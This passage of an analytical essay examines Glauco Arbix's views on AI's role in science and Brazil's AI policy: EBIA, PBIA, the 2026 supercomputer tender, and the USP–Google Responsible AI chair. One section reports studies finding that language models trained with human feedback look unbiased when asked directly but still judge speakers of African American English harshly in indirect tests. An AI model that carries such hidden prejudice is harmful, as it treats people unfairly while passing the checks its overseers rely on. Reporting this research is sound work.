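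His examples of scientific progress are less convincing. He lists advances of 2023 that he says would hardly have been possible without AI, among them a gene-editing treatment for sickle cell anaemia, the obesity drugs Ozempic and Wegovy, a malaria vaccine and AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold2, which has predicted more than 200 million structures, is plainly an achievement of AI, but he doesn't explain what AI contributed to the others.

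Fewer institutions can build frontier AI, even as more people can use AI. Arbix writes that from 2016 the lead passed from universities to the laboratories of large corporations, which control the high-performance computers and the data. He saw a conflict between a tendency towards ever larger models costing billions of dollars and one towards smaller, open-source systems whose developers were trying to catch up, but he didn't predict which would win. A scientist who relies on a company's closed model gains a useful assistant but can't inspect it, and may be unable to repeat an experiment after the company changes it.

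He hopes that AI can help with an older problem, the long decline in the average disruptiveness of papers and patents. Park, Leahey and Funk (2023) found this decline across 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents (Arbix writes 39 million) in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*. They measured whether later authors who cite a paper also cite the work it was based on. If later authors cite only the new paper, it has probably replaced what came before and counts as disruptive.

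Arbix weighs four explanations:

- scientists can't cope with the mass of accumulated knowledge, so they pick the easiest fruit and follow leading authors and journals along low-risk paths;
- funding hasn't kept up with the growth of research;
- pressure to publish makes scientists experiment less and take fewer risks;
- existing methods and theories are close to exhaustion as ways of explaining new phenomena.

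He considers the last of these the most relevant to AI, because it calls for a fundamental change in how people do science. His claim that AI can clearly help with all four is too generous. AI can search a vast literature and suggest unfamiliar methods, and it may make some research cheaper. But it doesn't change what universities reward, and a scientist under pressure to publish could use it to produce more cautious papers faster.

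The decline itself is also in dispute. Holst and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, point out that a paper whose references are missing from the database gets the highest score, because the database can't show later papers citing the work it built on. Such gaps are more common in older records, which makes early science look more disruptive than it was. If they are right, Arbix is offering four explanations for a decline that may have been largely a measurement error.

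### Covert bias after human feedback

In the dossier's introduction, Arbix also warns that trying to make chatbots less prejudiced through training with human feedback can have almost the opposite effect. In this method, people judge a model's answers, and developers then train it to give more of the kind those people approve. He bases the warning on *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann et al., 2024), which compared how five language models responded to African American English and standard American English.

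Without mentioning race, the researchers showed the models texts in each dialect and asked about the writer or speaker. The models associated African American English with more negative traits. They were also more likely to give its speakers less prestigious jobs, convict them of crimes and sentence them to death in hypothetical cases. When the researchers asked openly about African Americans, the answers were much more favourable. Human feedback didn't remove the prejudice about dialect, and it could widen the gap between what a model said openly and how it judged people. So Arbix's "opposite" is a little strong, since the training did improve the answers to open questions about African Americans. But a company that tests only those answers may wrongly conclude that it has solved the problem.

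Bai and colleagues (2025) later found a similar gap beyond dialect. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, they tested eight models trained to respect human values. The models did well when asked directly about prejudice but still showed stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health in indirect tests.

Arbix traces such prejudice to a lack of diversity among the people who research and develop AI. That can only be part of the cause, because the models learn from huge amounts of text that their developers didn't write. A more diverse team might still have thought to test for dialect sooner.

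## How does he think Brazil should catch up in AI?

Arbix thinks qualified people are the most important thing Brazil lacks. In his 2021 chapter on innovation in the digital age, he writes that no country can copy, absorb, adapt or develop technologies without them, and that they matter more than the technologies themselves. Few Brazilian companies are prepared to master AI even in part, and many settle for using technology made by others, which isn't always the most advanced.

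Arbix blames government as well as companies. Brazil's public agencies duplicate one another's work and compete, their budgets rise and fall, and they fail to follow through on their own initiatives. Companies treat this instability as an extra risk and add it to the cost of innovating. They make do with inadequate equipment or give up long projects, and small firms suffer most. He fears that Brazil could repeat its failure in microelectronics in the 1970s and 1980s.

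By 2024 he was also worried about computing power. That March, Arbix, Negri and colleagues (2024) wrote in *A economia do futuro precisa de foco e metas claras* that Brazilian research institutions and companies didn't even have computers that could run the large generative models efficiently. They saw data as a strength, because Brazil has "precious" public databases that its AI researchers could use together.

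### The race and the room it leaves

Arbix's 2020 article describes an AI oligopoly that is mainly American and Chinese. The 2021 chapter, which covers technology more broadly, describes a wider race. Arbix puts Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom at the front with the United States and China. South Korea, Canada, Israel, France and the Nordic countries are just behind, and India, Taiwan, Singapore and Russia are trying to overtake those ahead of them. He mentions China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and sees innovation moving towards Asia.

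In a lecture that November, Arbix said Brazil was "not necessarily" condemned to fall behind, because the new technologies weren't yet mature, but the country had to wake up fast. While a technology is still changing, the leaders' equipment and experience go out of date quickly, so a newcomer with good researchers has a chance of catching up.

This argument works better for uses of AI than for the largest models. Those models are still changing, but Arbix wrote in 2024 that they cost billions of dollars, and a latecomer needs that money whether or not the technology has matured. A Brazilian hospital network could more easily build a diagnostic tool on an existing model.

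Arbix wants Brazilian companies to compete abroad and join global production chains. He rejects the older approach of import substitution, which protects domestic industries so that they replace foreign goods, and warns that without contact with the most innovative economies Brazil will be stuck with copies and outdated technology. He also rejects another older approach, leaving innovation to the free market, which he calls a mythology. Research moves at a different pace from markets, so he wants government, universities and companies to plan together and share the risks.

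Of the institutions in the chapter, Arbix most admires Darpa, the US military's technology agency, which has only about 200 staff. Darpa starts from a public need and brings universities and companies together to meet it, and he credits it with making the internet and GPS possible. Brazilian agencies mostly start from what researchers propose. He would keep that system but add a second one, in which public bodies set large challenges, such as vaccines or smart farms, and invite others to take them on. He wants to protect this second system from the unstable budgets that, he says, have affected research on dengue and chikungunya. Protecting its budget may be the hardest part, since the new programmes would probably compete with the old ones for the same federal money.

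### Did he criticise EBIA?

In the November 2021 lecture, Arbix said a country shouldn't approve documents "as if they were strategies" when they lack a precise diagnosis, clear targets or clear priorities. He didn't name EBIA, which the government had issued less than eight months earlier. He may have had it in mind, but the lecture covered all of science and innovation policy, for which the government had issued another document in 2020. His ten proposals included a national strategy with a clear focus and a long-term pact to raise research and development spending to 2% of GDP within ten years.

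Arbix criticizes the government more openly in the chapter. He says a long-term innovation strategy has no place in the plans of a government that disdains knowledge and attacks education. He doesn't mention EBIA there either.

That year he also worked on a much more optimistic text, the British embassy's *A inteligência artificial no Brasil e no Reino Unido*, a report on possible cooperation between the two countries. The embassy sponsored researchers from C4AI and Cebrap to work on it, and Arbix is listed first in the C4AI team of six. The researchers describe the national AI strategy as still in preparation, so they evidently wrote that part before April 2021 and couldn't have judged the finished strategy. They expect Brazil to become a world reference in AI within a few years if technology policy and research funding remain stable.

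In the report, the team calls Brazil's innovation ecosystem "mature and sophisticated", but in the chapter he wrote alone, Arbix calls the innovation system low-performing. The chapter is the better guide to his opinion, because the report was a joint work intended to attract British partners. The team also cites studies by Accenture and Microsoft, which sell AI services, estimating that AI could add more than US$400 billion to Brazil's economy in 15 years, or raise GDP by 7% by 2030.

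None of these texts directly criticises EBIA, but other people did, in terms close to those on his slide. The lawyer Eduardo Magrani called it a strategy without strategy, late and short of detail, according to Paiva (2021), in *A EBIA é uma estratégia sem estratégia, diz Eduardo Magrani*. Chiarini and Silveira (2022) criticised it more systematically in *Exame comparativo das estratégias nacionais de inteligência artificial*, an Ipea paper. They asked whether the strategies of Brazil, Argentina, Chile, Colombia and South Korea rested on a study of the problem, gave data on how it had developed and explained what change to expect. They found that most of the diagnoses of the problem relied on insufficient and inconsistent evidence, and that even South Korea's strategy had gaps.

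### What a proper mission looks like

Arbix mildly criticised the industrial policy of Lula's government in a March 2024 op-ed in the business newspaper *Valor*, soon after the government had announced new guidelines organised around "missions". He wrote it with Fernanda De Negri, a director of Ipea; Helena Nader, president of the Brazilian Academy of Sciences; Laércio Cosentino, chairman of the software company Totvs; and the businessman Pedro Wongtschowski. They welcomed the return of industrial policy but found an "enormous gap" in its treatment of AI. They argued that a mission without clear targets doesn't concentrate effort on what the country needs. They also wanted public incentives to cover services, on which manufacturing increasingly depends.

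Their example of a good target comes from energy. A research centre at USP's engineering school aims to produce hydrogen for one US dollar a kilogram within five years, without subsidy, as part of a plan to make more of Brazil's strength in ethanol. The United States has given itself a decade to reach the same price. Any shortfall will be easy to measure. The centre also couldn't claim success if hydrogen cost $3 a kilogram to make and the government paid $2 of that, because a subsidy doesn't make the technology cheaper.

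The hydrogen project also has more than 400 researchers and support from Fapesp, Shell and Toyota. But the op-ed doesn't give the hydrogen's current cost, so readers can't judge how ambitious the target is.

For AI, the five authors relayed a proposal that an advisory council had made to the president. Under the proposal, Brazil's AI research groups would work together on data from the public health system (SUS), the statistics office (IBGE) and the education institute (Inep). Researchers who combined these sources might find, for example, that pupils' results fall in districts where a particular illness is common. Linking personal records also makes it easier to identify individuals, a danger the op-ed doesn't discuss.

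This proposal has no target like the one for hydrogen. The authors name the data and the people who would use it, but no result or deadline, so the proposal isn't yet a mission by their own definition. A comparable AI mission might be to halve the number of late diagnoses of a certain cancer within four years, using software trained on SUS records, at a fixed cost per patient.

### How far did PBIA meet his demands?

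PBIA gave Brazil a large plan for AI, which filled the gap in one sense. The government presented the proposal in July 2024, less than five months after the op-ed, though nothing suggests that the op-ed prompted it. According to Conselho Nacional de Ciência e Tecnologia's *IA para o Bem de Todos* (2024), the plan would include advanced Portuguese-language models trained on national data. The science ministry's August 2025 slides, *Plano IA para o Bem de Todos*, list R$3 billion for AI infrastructure, R$1.4 billion for data and software, and R$873 million for research and development. More than half of the plan's R$23 billion is credit, which is of little use to a university group that needs a computer and has no income to repay a loan.

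The plan comes closer than EBIA to his idea of a mission but still falls short of it. Its action sheets, also titled *Plano IA para o Bem de Todos*, give each action a challenge, a target and a budget. One action would create 27 teacher-training laboratories and expand 20 others for R$19 million. The number of laboratories is easy to check, but it doesn't measure whether teachers learn to use AI well. Another action provides R$152 million for doctoral scholarships abroad and leaves the funding agencies to set the targets.

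In its December 2025 evaluation, the Senado Federal said that both EBIA and PBIA lacked quantified targets and explicit time horizons. The action sheets show that this claim is too broad for PBIA, but the evaluators were right to ask how each action would lead to a social or economic result. They judged eight of their nine criteria only partly met and the ninth, risk management and internal control, insufficiently met.

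The evaluation's rapporteur was Senator Marcos Pontes, who had signed EBIA as Bolsonaro's science minister. His ministry wrote in the official text, *Estratégia Brasileira de Inteligência Artificial* (Diário Oficial da União, 2021), that the strategy needed constant monitoring, evaluation and adjustment. His report's criticism of EBIA is therefore more striking than its criticism of the Lula government's plan, which he had political reasons to fault.

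The Senate also explains why public data is harder to use jointly than the op-ed suggests. The databases follow different technical standards, and many can't easily exchange information. The evaluators recommend learning from the United States, where government, hospitals and manufacturers began to agree on common standards for health data in 2005. A 2009 law then made federal money depend on hospitals proving they used digital records, for example for electronic prescriptions, instead of paying them just to buy equipment. Brazil could attach similar conditions to the federal money it sends to states and cities for SUS.

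It is hard to tell how much of the R$23 billion the government has spent. The evaluators found no public panel linking spending to targets and results. The applied AI research centres were among the most tangible achievements they could identify, but the ministry and its partners started that programme in 2020, before either EBIA or PBIA.

Arbix and his co-authors described a shortage of computers, and on 20 August 2026 Lula announced a package that included a supercomputer near Natal, in the north-east. Jornal de Brasília's *Governo anuncia R$ 2,5 bi para IA, com supercomputador no RN* (2026) put the total at R$2.5 billion, including R$1 billion for the supercomputer and over R$1.3 billion for advanced computing and chips. Executive Digest's *Brasil anuncia pacote de 375 ME para desenvolver IA e supercomputador* (2026) put it at R$2.2 billion.

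The purchase soon ran into delays. The foundation in charge of the R$959 million tender first moved it from 8 October to 4 November, after the presidential runoff (Queiroz, 2026, *Compra de supercomputador é adiada e pode avançar durante transição de governo*). On 29 October it cancelled the November session too, to revise the technical specifications. Bidders must have another 35 working days once it publishes the new terms, so Queiroz (2026), in *Supercomputador de R$ 1 bilhão da IA brasileira pode ficar para 2027*, expected the choice of supplier to slip into 2027, the fourth of PBIA's five years. The tender fits Arbix's 2021 complaint about public programmes that change course and fail to follow through.

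He has written very little about PBIA itself. In the December 2025 article, Pacheco and colleagues said only that Brazil had taken "positive steps" with the strategy and the plan. They added that a leap in digital infrastructure and professional training was "more than urgent", which suggests they didn't think the plan had solved either problem. The praise is one sentence in an article written to launch something else, and we can't tell from it whether Arbix thinks PBIA's targets are good enough.

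### Why he went to Google

That article was prompted by the Cátedra IA Responsável (Responsible AI chair), which USP and Google created at the university's Institute of Advanced Studies in December 2025. The founders want it to produce knowledge about transparent and inclusive AI that would reduce inequality, improve health and education, and strengthen democratic institutions. It will also train students and professionals, arrange exchanges and encourage public debate. The article mentions simple, useful applications that Brazil could learn from, such as tools for farmers in Kenya and for detecting fake medicines in Nigeria. *Valor*, which published the article, has a seat on the chair's council.

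Pacheco, who holds the chair, had led Fapesp for nine years, including when it chose to fund C4AI. Introducing him at the launch, Arbix joked that Pacheco was no programmer but knew the country's science system better than anyone. He admitted that the chair's team couldn't design new algorithms but said it could find people who could. The team itself would work on regulation, the labour market and the safety of AI systems.

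Arbix said he went to Google because Brazil has trouble mastering AI and needs to learn, absorb and develop it quickly, and Google is one of the world's leaders in the field. He also said the company had been open to dialogue and was investing more in Brazil. The choice follows from his 2021 argument that a country learns by working with those at the frontier.

But in 2024 Arbix had accused the companies that dominate AI of holding back regulation. A chair created with Google will propose regulation that Google would have to obey. At the launch, Arbix acknowledged that a company and a university are different kinds of institution and might disagree. He promised dialogue and mutual respect, and said the chair would confront the risks of AI at every step, with proposals that balance public safety and innovation.

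That reply depends on goodwill. Neither the speech nor the article explains how much Google contributes, who chooses the research topics or whether the company can see results before publication. A published agreement on those points would protect the chair's independence better than respect between the partners. If its researchers concluded that Brazil should let inspectors test Google's models before release, they would need to know that they could publish this without risking the next year's funding.

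### The case for sovereignty first

Many Brazilians would begin with technological sovereignty, the country's ability to control the technology it depends on. According to Brasil de Fato's *Governo Lula lança plano brasileiro para inteligência artificial* (2026), the government presented its August 2026 measures in these terms. If Brazil runs its hospitals and schools on a foreign company's model, that company can raise the price or change the terms, and its home government may be able to restrict access. The Senate's evaluators similarly praise Bill 2338/2023 for helping the state avoid dependence on suppliers in defence, surveillance, the environment and public health.

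From this point of view, the partnership with Google could worsen the problem it is meant to solve. In their December article, Pacheco, Freire and Arbix welcome Google's plans to open an engineering office at a São Paulo research institute in 2026 and hire Brazilians to work on technology that billions of people use. They see this as a way to develop Brazilian talent. Someone who puts sovereignty first could see the same engineers as a loss to Brazilian universities and companies, which can rarely match Google's salaries.

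Arbix's best answer is that isolation doesn't produce independence. Brazil tried to build up its industry through protectionism, and he thinks it has only partly given up that outdated idea. The government's programme also relies on foreigners. Days before the August announcement, Jornal de Brasília's *Lula muda planos e deve gastar R$ 2 bi em dois supercomputadores* (2026) reported a plan to buy one American and one Chinese supercomputer. The package that followed included a Brazilian cloud service but also a partnership with China to develop new models, according to InfoMoney's *Brasil terá supercomputador entre os 10 maiores do mundo* (2026). Having two foreign suppliers gives Brazil more bargaining power than having one, but it still depends on them.

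Even so, a public supercomputer, unlike the chair, would let researchers train and run large models without a company's permission. It would need skilled users, and Arbix hopes the chair will help train them. The Senate's evaluators also warned that equipment could go underused because the government had no clear plan for running costs, maintenance or shared access. Until the government buys the machine, many researchers will have to do their most ambitious work on computers owned by companies like Google.
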